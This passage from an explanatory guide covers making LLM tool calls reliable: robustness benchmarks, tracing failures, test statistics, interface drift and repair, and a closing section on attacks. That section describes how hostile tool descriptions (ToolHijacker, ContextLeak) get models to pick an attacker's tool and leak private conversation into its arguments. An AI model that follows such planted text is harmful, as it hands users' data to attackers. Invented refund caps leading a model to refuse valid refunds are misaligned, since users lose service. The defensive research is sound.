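- **Running the tool:** an unavailable service, conflicting attempts or unclear error messages.

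Each kind came in light, medium and heavy versions. Seven models attempted 48 unchanged cases for each family and 48 cases for each version of each change, which gives

7 × [(4 × 48) + (14 × 3 × 48)] = 15,456 records.

When the change affected the listing or the request, the model only had to write the correct call. When the change affected the tool's result or how the tool ran, the model made its call, received the altered response and then had to give the correct final answer.

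| What changed | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.979 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Tool listing | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.968 |
| Request | 0.773 | 0.700 | 0.809 |
| Running the tool | 0.688 | 0.616 | 0.748 |
| Tool result | 0.455 | 0.319 | 0.568 |

Clean scores were a poor predictor of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen-Plus all had perfect clean scores, but with damaged results they scored 0.568, 0.512 and 0.380.

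The measured effect of damage also depends on the baseline. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest score on damaged results, 0.319. It scored 0.750 on the unchanged cases in the tool-result family, so the damage accounts for a drop of 43 points. Comparing with its overall clean score of 0.927 would overstate the drop as 61 points.

Heavier changes generally did more harm, with average success at 0.869 for light changes, 0.724 for medium ones and 0.491 for heavy ones. There were exceptions, because a severe fault can be easier to recognise. An outright error message, for example, is less ambiguous than a mixture of old and partial data. When the fault was in running the tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.431 with medium changes but 0.556 with heavy ones.

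### Results that people couldn't recover either

The most damaging of the 14 changes removed information from the tool's result. Average success fell to 0.142, but some of these cases may have had no recoverable answer. A person examined 60 of the damaged results and judged that the original answer could still be at least partly worked out from all 20 of the lightly damaged results, 14 of the 20 moderately damaged ones and 7 of the 20 heavily damaged ones.

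The benchmark still required the original answer every time. If a result no longer contains the refund amount or any way to calculate it, the best response is to report that the amount is missing. The benchmark counted that response as a failure, just like a made-up number, so the low score doesn't distinguish careful models from careless ones.

Zheng and colleagues see a weakness in the models, because the person judged 68.3 per cent of the results recoverable while the best model answered only 27.8 per cent correctly. The comparison is uneven, because the person's figure includes partial answers and records only whether recovery seemed possible, while the models had to produce the exact answer. But the models did have a real problem with the lightly damaged cases. The person examined 20 of these and judged them all at least partly recoverable, yet in 25 of the 48 light cases, none of the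 seven models succeeded.

This objection doesn't change the main ranking. Leaving out the cases with missing information raises average success on damaged results from 0.455 to about 0.56, still well below the 0.688 for faults in running the tool. Models had trouble with damaged results even when the information was present but rearranged, wrong or mixed with competing answers.

The shop can avoid the scoring problem by marking each damaged result as recoverable or not before any model sees it. If `amount_usd` is missing but the rate is there, the model should calculate 96 × 1.10. If both are missing, the test should count a refund as a failure and an honest explanation as a success. Having two people mark the results separately helps, because a case they disagree on isn't a fair test of the model.

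### Tracing a failure to its earliest stage

For each failed case, ToolRobustBench records both the visible error and its likely source. A program runs through a fixed series of checks:

1. Did the model make a call?
2. Is the call in a valid format?
3. Does the named tool exist?
4. Is it the right tool?
5. Are the required arguments present?
6. Are their values correct?
7. Is the final result correct?

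The first check that fails gives the visible error. The program then compares it with the errors that the change could be expected to cause, directly or indirectly. If the error is an indirect effect, the program traces it back to the earliest stage that could explain it. For example, suppose an obscure name makes the model choose the wrong tool and then fill in that tool's arguments. The visible error may be a wrong argument, but the program records the choice of tool as the source.

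The visible error was not the source of the failure in 63.8 per cent of failures in running the tool and 35.2 per cent of those caused by changes to the listing. For damaged results, the figure was 0.3 per cent, since little happens between reading a result and answering. When requests were altered, 89.9 per cent of failures were wrong choices of tool. A developer who saw a bad argument in the log and rewrote the argument descriptions might therefore leave the source of the failure in place.

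These labels depend partly on the program's rules, which take into account what the researchers changed. A developer reading a live log doesn't have that information. The researchers also checked 98 failures by working out whether correcting the error at its supposed source would have made the task succeed. It would have in 71 cases, but 48 of these had only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 cases where one error seemed to have caused another are more informative, and the correction would have worked in 23 of them. It would have worked in none of the 22 cases with several independent errors. It also would have worked in none of the failures in running the tool, the type of failure the program most often traced to an earlier stage.

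#### Rerunning instead of reading

A developer has to test the suspected cause of a live failure by running the task again. Suppose the log shows that a customer asked for a refund on a dozen mugs, the model converted 80 euros, and the shop refunded 88 dollars for ten mugs. The first wrong value is the 80, which could come from bad arithmetic or from misreading "a dozen" as ten. The developer can change the 80 to the correct 96 and let the model continue. If the refund comes out as 105.60 dollars but the quantity is still 10, that would suggest the model misread "a dozen". The developer can confirm this by running the whole task several times with "a dozen" and several times with "12".

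Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim about the cause of a failure needs a rerun of this kind, from the same saved state with only one thing changed. A person or model reading a finished log can see that two events occurred together, but not whether one caused the other.

A saved state can be incomplete. The pair tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved this as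 well, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in every run, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. The shop's developer should therefore replay the unchanged case and compare every call with the original log before changing anything.

Random variation in the model can also make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step, reruns everything after it, and identifies the step as the cause if at least one replacement turns failure into success. If the model would succeed in 20 per cent of reruns from that point anyway, five replacements with no effect would still produce at least one success 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reduces this risk by resampling a step and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. A developer can rerun the task from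 the suspected step about twenty times with the change and twenty times without it, then compare the success rates.

### Combined changes and attempted repairs

Real faults can occur together, so ToolRobustBench includes five pairs of changes, such as vague tool descriptions with a distracting request. With medium changes, average success was 0.448 for the pairs, compared with 0.621 for the more damaging change in each pair on its own. With heavy changes, the figures were 0.200 and 0.292. The worst combinations paired similar tools or a contradictory request with a result that contained competing answers.

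Combining two changes should lower success more than either change alone, even if they don't interact. If their effects were independent, average success would be about 0.55 for the medium pairs and 0.21 for the heavy pairs. These estimates are only approximate because they multiply average scores. The heavy pairs came close to their estimate, but the medium pairs did worse than theirs, which suggests that those changes made each other more harmful. A developer who has tested only single changes can multiply their success rates for a first estimate, but should treat it as optimistic.

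Two small repair trials used GPT-5.4 mini. In the first, the model initially scored 21 out of 30 on tasks with altered tool listings, and most of its failures came from choosing the wrong tool. Adding a recognisable alias next to each obscure name raised the score to 30. In the second, with altered requests, the model also started at 21 out of 30, and instructions to reason step by step about the arguments did not change its score. The researchers had expected this because the labels identified the choice of tool as the source of the failures.

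The first trial is good evidence that names caused those failures, but aliases largely undo the change the researchers made. The second trial gives weaker evidence because, with 30 tasks, it could easily miss a small benefit. Still, the method is useful and takes little effort. Before adopting a repair, the shop can test it on the failed twins and their unchanged versions to check that it fixes the fault without breaking cases that already worked.

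### Harsher changes and longer tasks

These rankings depend on which changes a benchmark includes. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, nearly all small and open, on 22 kinds of change. Altered "observations" reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent, but the benchmark uses that word for typing errors and paraphrases in requests and tool descriptions, not for the content of tool results. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that damaged tool results do the most harm.

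The bigger difference is in the tool listing. Misleading information about tools, such as a wrong tool whose name ends in "Fast", reduced accuracy by roughly 40 per cent, far more than the changed listings in ToolRobustBench did. This may be partly because the models were small, but a misleading name also steers the model towards the wrong tool, while an obscure name only gives it less information. The shop should test both kinds.

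Zhou and colleagues also give full credit to a model that retries the right tool after a timeout. Retrying is sensible for a weather lookup, but a second call to `issue_refund` could pay the customer twice. A developer who uses a public benchmark needs to check that its correct answers are also correct for their own tools.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to tasks with many steps. Its changes to requests and tools were tuned to harm a reference model as much as possible while keeping every task solvable, which avoids the problem of unrecoverable answers. Models got credit for a right answer only if every step was valid. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by 20.8 per cent on average, and faulty tools did more harm than faulty requests. On one set of conversational tasks, GPT-5.2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.72 with altered requests and to 0.61 with altered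 tool behaviour. The greater harm from faulty tools supports the ranking in ToolRobustBench, although here outright tool failures did the most harm and incomplete results did relatively little, perhaps because enough information always remained to solve the task.

ReliabilityBench combines repeated runs, reworded requests and tool faults in one test. When requests were reworded, Gemini 2.0 Flash's successes fell from 155 to 141 in 160 runs (96.9 to 88.1 per cent). The benchmark covers only 20 tasks and two older models, and it repeats each setting just twice. Gupta concludes that limits on the number of calls do more harm than other faults, but the model succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with those limits and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults, and a difference of two runs is far too small to support that conclusion.

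Tests of single handoffs can't replace tests of whole tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found that good performance on parts of a task doesn't reliably carry over to the whole.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant handles 300 test refunds without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may simply not have come up. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

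(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take roughly 4,700 trials.

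The trials have to be independent. Running 20 requests 15 times each produces 300 results but tests only 20 situations. Twins made from one starting case are not independent either. Each model's 2,208 records in ToolRobustBench come from sets of 48 starting tasks, so they are better evidence of how changes to those tasks affect results than of how often a live system would fail.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of requests in the test. If 5 per cent of requests are unusual, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if the assistant handles all 15 correctly, its failure rate on unusual requests could still be as high as 18 per cent. The developer needs 300 unusual requests to lower that limit to 1 per cent. It is therefore better to test each kind separately and combine the error rates, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the shop.

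Exact checks work for calls and payments, but developers often use a language model to judge written replies, and the judge makes mistakes too. As with automatic checks on tool results, false alarms can outnumber real ones when faults are rare. If 1 per cent of replies are bad, a judge that catches 90 per cent of them but also rejects 3 per cent of good ones will report a failure rate of about 3.9 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a statistical test that allows for both kinds of mistake when deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The shop can estimate the judge's error rates by having people check separate samples of the replies it accepted and rejected.

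None of these limits covers an attacker who adapts. The 3/n rule assumes that future requests will be drawn in the same way as the test requests, but an attacker looks for requests that cause failures. Even 3,000 trials without a failure don't rule out the one wording in 10,000 that an attacker could find and reuse. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, reports that attacks designed for one model succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. Testing against such attackers requires people or programs that keep adapting their attacks to what the assistant does.

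## Keeping calls correct when tools and interfaces change

A test result applies only to the interface that the developer tested. Suppose the shop's payments team later renames `card_last4` to `card_suffix`. Refunds work as before, but the model now has to write a different call. This is interface drift, where a tool's name, description, schema or neighbouring tools change after deployment but what the tool does stays the same.

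### How interfaces drift

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent. The researchers then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 models on tasks before and after. GPT-5.4 did 13.7 per cent worse on the changed servers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4 per cent worse. Added and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. Some changes altered what the tools did, so these figures cover more than drift in the strict sense.

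Renaming a field causes errors if the model keeps using the old name. This is more likely if the developer updates the schema but leaves an old example in the description, because the tool definition then contains two names for one field. Adding a tool can also affect calls to existing ones. If the shop adds a tool called `issue_credit`, described as "Give a customer their money back as store credit", some requests that used to go to `issue_refund` may go there instead, even though `issue_refund` hasn't changed.

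The model and the harness can also change. Models write their calls in different formats, so the harness needs a matching parser, the program that extracts the call from the model's text. Red Hat, a software company, gives the example of one model that labels its values "arguments" and another that uses "parameters". A parser written for the first label may pass the tool an empty set of values when it reads the second. Another parser may keep only the first of several calls. Either fault can appear when a developer switches models or the provider updates the current one.

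In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) measured the effect of a mismatch between a model and its setup. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 on simple Python tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with a setup based on general guidance for its model family, and 0.96 with a setup made for that model. The setups differed in the parser and in the template, which lays out the tools and instructions for the model. On 200 requests, replacing either the parser or the template alone recovered no calls, but replacing both recovered 196.

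The server reported no errors under the faulty setup, even though 166 of the 200 replies contained a call in JSON. An operator looking only at the parsed calls would have concluded that the model had not called its tools.

### Repairing an invalid call

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests a way to correct calls after an interface changes, without retraining the model. The software, SchemaShield-Lite, checks each call and, if it is invalid, gives the model one chance to repair it.

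Suppose the shop has renamed the `card_last4` field of `issue_refund` but left the old name in an example in the tool's description. When the customer asks for the usual refund on a dozen mugs, the model writes the same call as before the change, including `"card_last4": "0417"`.

The repair has three steps:

1. The software validates the call by checking the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. It reports two errors here: `card_suffix` is missing, and `card_last4` is not a field of this tool. The harness doesn't run the call, so no money moves.
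2. If the call has no tool name, the software asks the model to try again with all the visible tools, and takes the name from the new call. This call already names `issue_refund`, so the software skips the step.
3. The software sends the model the conversation, the invalid call, the list of errors and a "tool card", which is a short summary of the tool's current fields and their types. The model then writes the call once more, and it has to use the same tool if the model's provider supports that restriction.

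The repaired call has `"card_suffix": "0417"` in place of the old field. The harness should also check that the order, quantity and amount are unchanged, since only a name was wrong.

As with any schema check, the validator catches this error only if the schema requires the new field or forbids unknown ones.

### How well repair worked

The main experiment tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, which is based on dialogues among several people, and 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The researchers put old examples in the descriptions and renamed and reordered fields. They also added one distractor, an unneeded tool with a similar description, to each DICE-BENCH task and three to each Berkeley task.

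| Measure | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy after drift | 0.717 | 0.580 |
| Accuracy after drift and repair | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| Cases broken by drift that repair fixed | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |
| Share of cases that triggered a repair | 16% | 32% |
| Extra tokens used by repair | 32.6% | 47.1% |

A repair took 13 seconds on average in a timed rerun of the Berkeley test. Only some requests needed one, so the average delay over all requests was about 3.5 seconds.

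A second attempt alone helped much less than the full repair. In separate runs, repeating the same prompt raised accuracy from 0.713 to 0.727 on DICE-BENCH and from 0.590 to 0.610 on Berkeley. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools raised accuracy to 0.753 and 0.625, and the full repair raised it to 0.813 and 0.795.

The specific errors therefore seem to matter, although the plain retry was a weak baseline because the researchers ran the model at its least random setting, where the same prompt mostly produces the same call. The repair step also allowed longer output than the first attempt, which may have helped with incomplete calls.

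Some of the gain from repair was unrelated to drift. Of the 29 cases that repair fixed on DICE-BENCH, the model had also got 10 wrong with the original interface, as it had 12 of the 45 on Berkeley. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report that repair never broke a correct answer. The design almost guarantees this, because repair starts only when a call is invalid, and invalid calls are nearly always wrong.

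#### Distractors did the most damage

When the researchers tested each kind of drift separately on DICE-BENCH, old examples lowered accuracy by 1.3 points (four of 300 cases) and changed fields lowered it by 0.7 points (two cases). Adding one distractor lowered it by 4.7 points, almost as much as all three kinds of drift together (5.0). The score on the unchanged interface varied by three cases between these runs, so the two smaller losses may be chance.

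Each of these DICE-BENCH tasks originally came with a single tool, so the distractor gave the model a choice of tools it hadn't had before. Adding a fifth tool at the shop might do less harm. Still, the result agrees with what Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found when they added similar tools.

Across both benchmarks, drift broke 67 cases that the model had previously got right. In 65 of them, the new call was invalid or incomplete, often with no tool name, and in the other two a value was wrong. In none of these cases did the model make a complete, valid call to a distractor. This helps explain why repair did so well, since a validator can detect a missing name but not a plausible call to the wrong tool.

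#### Limits of repair

The researchers invented the tool changes themselves. They compared them with 11 real changes announced by Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services other software can call, and found that six matched their categories directly and three came close. This is some evidence that the kinds of change are realistic, but it doesn't show how often each occurs.

The results also varied by model. On the Berkeley tasks, repair raised a larger Qwen model from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama-4-Scout only from 0.635 to 0.665. Llama often left out the tool's name, and in 43 cases the software never identified the intended tool. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.5 points to drift and regained 2.0, a difference small enough to be chance. Stronger models may therefore have less to gain from repair.

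Repair can't help with a call that is valid but wrong. After drift, 22 of the 85 wrong answers on DICE-BENCH and 11 of the 84 on Berkeley passed the validator. These totals include cases the model had already got wrong before drift.

Two features of the method are risky for payments. First, the repair prompt requires the model to infer every required field from the conversation, which suits a benchmark where the conversation always contains the answer. If the shop's customer never mentioned a card, the model may make up the four digits. Second, the repair keeps the model's original choice of tool. If the model called `issue_refund` for a customer who only asked where the money was, the outdated field name would have blocked the payment, and the repair would let it through. The shop should allow a repair to end in a question to the customer and apply its usual payment checks to every repaired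 call.

### Forcing output to fit the schema

Constrained generation prevents an invalid call instead of repairing it. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one the software removes every candidate that would break the schema. When the model reaches the card field, it can write `card_suffix` but not `card_last4`. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which compares programs that do this, found that the technique can also speed up generation by 50 per cent. The programs support different schema features, so the shop would have to check that its own program enforces the four-digit pattern.

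Constrained generation mainly improves the format of calls. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls in a valid format by 15.5 points, but the share that matched the expected call by only 5.5 points. Llama and Mistral models that already wrote every call in a valid format did not improve.

Enforcing the schema helps more when a model calls tools that aren't in its listing. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B coding problems and a single tool, `run_tests`. In 22 of 100 problems, the model instead called the function it was supposed to write. Enforcing the schema eliminated these calls, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61.

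The same constraint can make a model less likely to abstain. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three very small Qwen3 models in English and Korean, restricting their answers to ten tool names or "None". The models chose the right tool more often with the restriction than without it in all six combinations of model and language. But they correctly answered "None" less often in four of the six, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly improve in the other two.

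A constraint limits length as well as wording, so Lee also tested unconstrained answers that stopped after one line. Compared with those answers, the constraint turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions, 545 of which had been unreadable before. It mostly made the output readable rather than improving the model's judgment. Larger models may behave differently, but a developer who adds a constraint should leave the model a way to decline and test whether the model still uses it.

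### Rewriting names and descriptions

Clearer wording can prevent some bad calls, as in the small trial where adding recognisable aliases to obscure tool names fixed every failure. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite tool descriptions. They began with examples that included records of successful and failed calls, then increasingly used examples with only the original listing. The trained model could then write descriptions for tools that no model had called before.

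One of their examples is a tool that finds the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent sent "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. After the tool's description specified the "full title", the agent sent *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call worked.

GPT-4.1 completed 44.6 per cent of multi-step requests with descriptions rewritten by a specially trained model, compared with 33.5 per cent with the originals. Much of this gain didn't require special training. When an ordinary language model rewrote the descriptions according to general guidelines, GPT-4.1 completed 41.5 per cent, and it did slightly better on single-step requests than with the trained model's descriptions. The trained model had a bigger advantage when the researchers added up to 150 extra tools. Stronger models gained little on the Berkeley leaderboard,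 with Gemini 3 Pro improving by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.4. The shop has only a few tools, so careful editing by hand is probably enough.

Automatic rewriting can also introduce errors. Guo and colleagues warn that their model may invent limits the tool doesn't have, such as a maximum value. If a description of `issue_refund` wrongly capped refunds at 100 dollars, the assistant might refuse the refund for twelve mugs. Descriptions can go out of date when the model changes. GPT-4.1 did worse on the main benchmark with descriptions rewritten by EasyTool, an earlier method designed for older models, than with the original descriptions.

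A model can keep using the same names for tools and fields even when the real names change. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, had each model suggest 32 names for a tool or field based on its description. They chose the name with the most near-duplicates among the suggestions, on the theory that the model had often seen such names in training. A translation table then mapped the chosen names to the real ones. Scores for small models rose by up to 17 points, and calls to tools that don't exist fell by 80 per cent.

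The shop can handle its renamed field with a translation table, without this sampling. The harness keeps showing the model `card_last4` and changes the name to `card_suffix` just before it runs the tool. When the developer knows about a rename, this takes less computation and is more predictable than having the model repair every call. It is safe only if the field's meaning hasn't changed. If `card_suffix` now required six digits, translating the name would hide that change.

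### Choosing tools in ordinary language

In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) have the model choose tools without writing a structured call. The model first considers which tools are relevant, then lists every tool with "YES" or "NO" beside it. A simple program reads the list and runs the tools marked "YES", and a separate step writes the reply.

Ten models answered messages to a music venue's customer service and to a mental health assistant. They chose exactly the right tools in 69.1 per cent of trials with ordinary structured calls and 87.5 per cent with the lists. Open models improved by 26.1 percentage points on average and closed models by 10.6. The lists also used 31.4 per cent fewer tokens overall, because the prompt no longer needed JSON definitions.

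The 6,400 trials used only 32 different messages, so they provide less evidence than 6,400 independent trials would. Besides avoiding JSON, the method had the model think first, consider every tool, and choose tools separately from writing the reply, so the gain may not come from avoiding JSON.

None of the tools in the test took arguments. The shop could use a list like this to decide between `refund_status` and `issue_refund`, but the model would still have to supply the order, quantity, amount and card in the exact format the tool expects. Renaming the card field would cause the same problem as before. Adding or changing a tool also means editing the prompt, and requests that need no tool take longer because the model still has to work through the list.

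### Training on varied interfaces

Developers who can train the model can try to make it depend less on tool and argument names. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced these names with random strings in many training examples and changed the correct answers to match. If `issue_refund` becomes `x7Qp`, the model can identify the tool only from its description. The researchers also added 7,500 examples in which no suitable tool was available, because training on calls alone had made the model worse at abstaining.

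When the researchers scrambled the names in a test, Hammer's scores dropped much less than those of a comparable model, which fell sharply. Masking names in more of the training examples slowed learning on the training task but helped the model with unfamiliar tools. *ToolPRM* (2025) later found only a small benefit from masking names. It trained one model to guide another model's calls as they were being written, and masking raised the average score from 84.90 to 85.61.

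Training on altered interfaces need not reduce performance on unaltered tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of a small model entirely on altered examples. It scored 0.643 on unaltered tasks, compared with 0.638 for a version trained on clean examples.

It is more doubtful whether the training prepares a model for new kinds of change. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 2,748 tasks with up to 32 versions of the tool listing, all allowing the same actions. Renaming tools or removing descriptions made little difference to most models, consistent with the small effect of renaming on DICE-BENCH. Structural changes did more damage. Combining all the tools in a subject area into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, and some versions that split one action across several calls reduced older models' success almost to zero.

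The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, either on the original listing alone or on seven versions of it. The table gives its success rates on three difficult versions and the effect of adding to the prompt one sentence that explained how to call the tools.

| Version of the listing | Untrained | One-sentence instruction | Trained on the original | Trained on seven versions |
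|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All tools in a subject area combined | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| One action split into open, write and commit steps | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Model must look up the argument names first | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

All three versions were among the seven in the training data. In a further experiment, the improvement carried over to new combinations of familiar changes, but not to kinds of change absent from training. On real benchmarks, the gain averaged 3 points for versions the model had trained on and 0.3 for the others. For a single planned change, adding a sentence to the prompt is worth trying first, since it takes almost no effort and recovered much of the loss in two of the three cases.

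### Releasing a new interface

A release should start with a comparison of the old and new tool listings. A program can list every changed name, type, default, required field and description, along with any new tools. It should also report changes that look harmless. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that 14.5 per cent of 580 tool schema changes that left every old call valid also widened what an agent could do, for example by adding an argument for a path to a local file. Most of these came from two software packages, so the rate elsewhere may be much lower.

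Comparing listings will not reveal every change in behaviour. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found two releases of a Git server that had the same relevant listing, but one created a file in response to a call that the other rejected. Defaults can also differ between versions. If a call omits the `private` field, version 1.4 of GitHub's server creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. A call that relies on the 1.4 default will therefore expose the repository if the operator has gone back to 1.3. Stating `private: true` keeps the repository private in both versions. The shop should likewise make important choices required fields, so that a refund never depends on a default.

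Next, the developer reruns the paired tests, with the old listing for one twin and the new listing for the other. The cases should include requests that a new tool might attract, such as "Can I have my money back as credit?" Liu, Tan and colleagues found that about 100 requests were enough to rank different listings almost as well as the full set. A sample of that size is useful for choosing between designs, but detecting a loss of one or two points takes many more cases.

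The shop should then pin its versions, which means keeping each component at an exact release until someone deliberately changes it. Besides the tools, it should pin the model, template and parser, because an update to any of these three can stop the harness from recognising calls. When a tool change would break old calls, *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends a new major version number and a period in which the old schema still works. For example, the refund tool could accept both `card_last4` and `card_suffix` for a month.

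Calls waiting for approval need special care because a tool update can change what they do. Kim and Kang had GPT-5.6 Sol write a call, then changed the tool's default while the call waited. All 12 calls tested took on the new meaning, although their text hadn't changed. Pinning each call to the tool's original version prevents this, but it also blocks harmless calls once that version is gone. In one test, exact pinning blocked all six waiting calls, although three were still safe. For refunds, the shop can accept these unnecessary blocks, have the model rewrite the call from the new listing, and ask for approval again.

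After the release, the shop should watch the repair rate, the share of calls that the validator sends back. If the rate is normally 1 per cent, 500 calls will produce about five repairs. Fifteen or more would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 such batches, so a count that high would be a good reason to look for an outdated example or a renamed field.

A low repair rate can also be a bad sign. If a new parser fails to recognise the model's calls, the validator has nothing to check and the rate falls to zero. The shop should therefore track how many refund requests lead to any call, and compare a few raw outputs with what the parser extracted.

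## How attackers redirect calls and data

Stale exchange rates and renamed fields cause wrong calls by accident, but an attacker can cause them deliberately by writing text that the model will read during a task. The attacker can get this text to the model by adding their own tool to the tool listing or by writing something that a tool later returns.

Both routes work because the model reads the developer's instructions, the tool listing, the customer's message and any earlier tool results as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but no mechanism forces the model to treat some parts as commands and others as information. The model learned the distinction from examples and sometimes gets it wrong. By contrast, a program that uses a database can send the command and the customer's data separately, so nothing the customer types can become a command. OpenAI conceded in December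 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

A model can't ignore everything in its data that resembles an instruction, because some of it is useful. The description of `refund_status` includes advice on when to use the tool, and the error message that follows "a dozen" is in effect an instruction to send an integer. A model that disregarded both would make more mistakes. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as ordinary steps of the task and carried them out along with the user's request.

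Hostile text doesn't have to look like an instruction. *Imprompter* (2024), an early demonstration, used automatic optimisation to produce text that looks meaningless to a person but makes a model write a tool call chosen by the attacker. Many later attacks use ordinary sentences instead.

### Hostile tools in the listing

The shop might let its assistant use tools from a public catalogue, where anyone can publish a tool and write its name and description. Even harmless edits to a description can multiply how often models call a tool, and an attacker can search for the wording that gets it called most.

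*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that gets a model to choose the attacker's tool. It targets systems in which a search program shortlists tools before the model chooses one, so the hostile tool must be both shortlisted and chosen. The attacker knows which kind of task to capture, such as questions about the weather, but not how users will phrase them. The attacker also can't see the other tools, the search program or the model, or send any test requests, so they build a replica of the system from other components and use it to refine the hostile tool's description. One part of the description gets the tool shortlisted, and the other makes the model prefer it.

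The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama models, with one collection of 199 tools and another of 9,650. For each collection, they wrote 100 requests for each of seven tasks. The models chose the hostile tool for 70 to 100 per cent of requests, depending on the model, the collection and the version of the attack. GPT-4o chose the hostile tool 96.4 per cent of the time in the small collection and 85.1 per cent in the large one under the version that needs no access to a model's internal workings. A single hostile tool among 9,650 reached the shortlist of five at least 95 per cent of the time.

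A smaller test, on one task with GPT-4o, measured what each part of the description contributed.

| Description of the hostile tool | On the shortlist (%) | Chosen by the model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the part written for the search program | 100 | 5 |
| Only the part written for the model | 65 | 63 |
| Both parts | 100 | 99 |

As with legitimate tools, the chance that the attacker's tool is chosen is the chance that the search program shortlists it multiplied by the chance that the model then picks it. When the tool's description contained only the part written for the model, GPT-4o picked the tool in 63 of the 65 cases where it was shortlisted (about 97 per cent), but the search program missed it in a third of all cases. Cruder attacks, which used hand-written descriptions that openly ordered the model to pick the tool, succeeded only 0.4 to 32 per cent of the time, largely because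 the search program seldom returned them.

These rates apply only once the hostile tool is in the library, and getting it there may be the hardest part for a real attacker. All eight models are now old, and the prompt required them to choose exactly one tool, so they couldn't decline.

#### Making the model hand over data

An attacker whose tool is chosen gets only the arguments the model sends to it, so the gain can be limited. For a weather tool, the arguments might be just the name of a city. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, designed tool descriptions that make the model both choose the tool and put private context into its arguments. They targeted the user's request, the earlier conversation and the list of the user's other tools.

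The attacker knows which agent product the victim uses and can run a copy of it, but doesn't know which language model the victim's copy uses, what the victim has written or which other tools are installed. The attacker trains a small model to write tool names and descriptions by trying them on 800 simulated users. The reward depends on whether the agent picks the tool and how much of the context it passes in the arguments. The resulting descriptions present the extra information as something the tool needs to work correctly, and contain no explicit commands.

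The table gives the results for the earlier conversation. The last column shows how closely what the tool received matches the original, where 1 means a word-for-word copy. It covers only cases where the model chose the tool.

| Model behind the victim's agent | Chose the hostile tool (%) | Similarity of the leaked conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B (used to train the attack) | 89 | 0.85 |
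| Qwen3.5-9B | 77 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 70 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65 | 0.94 |

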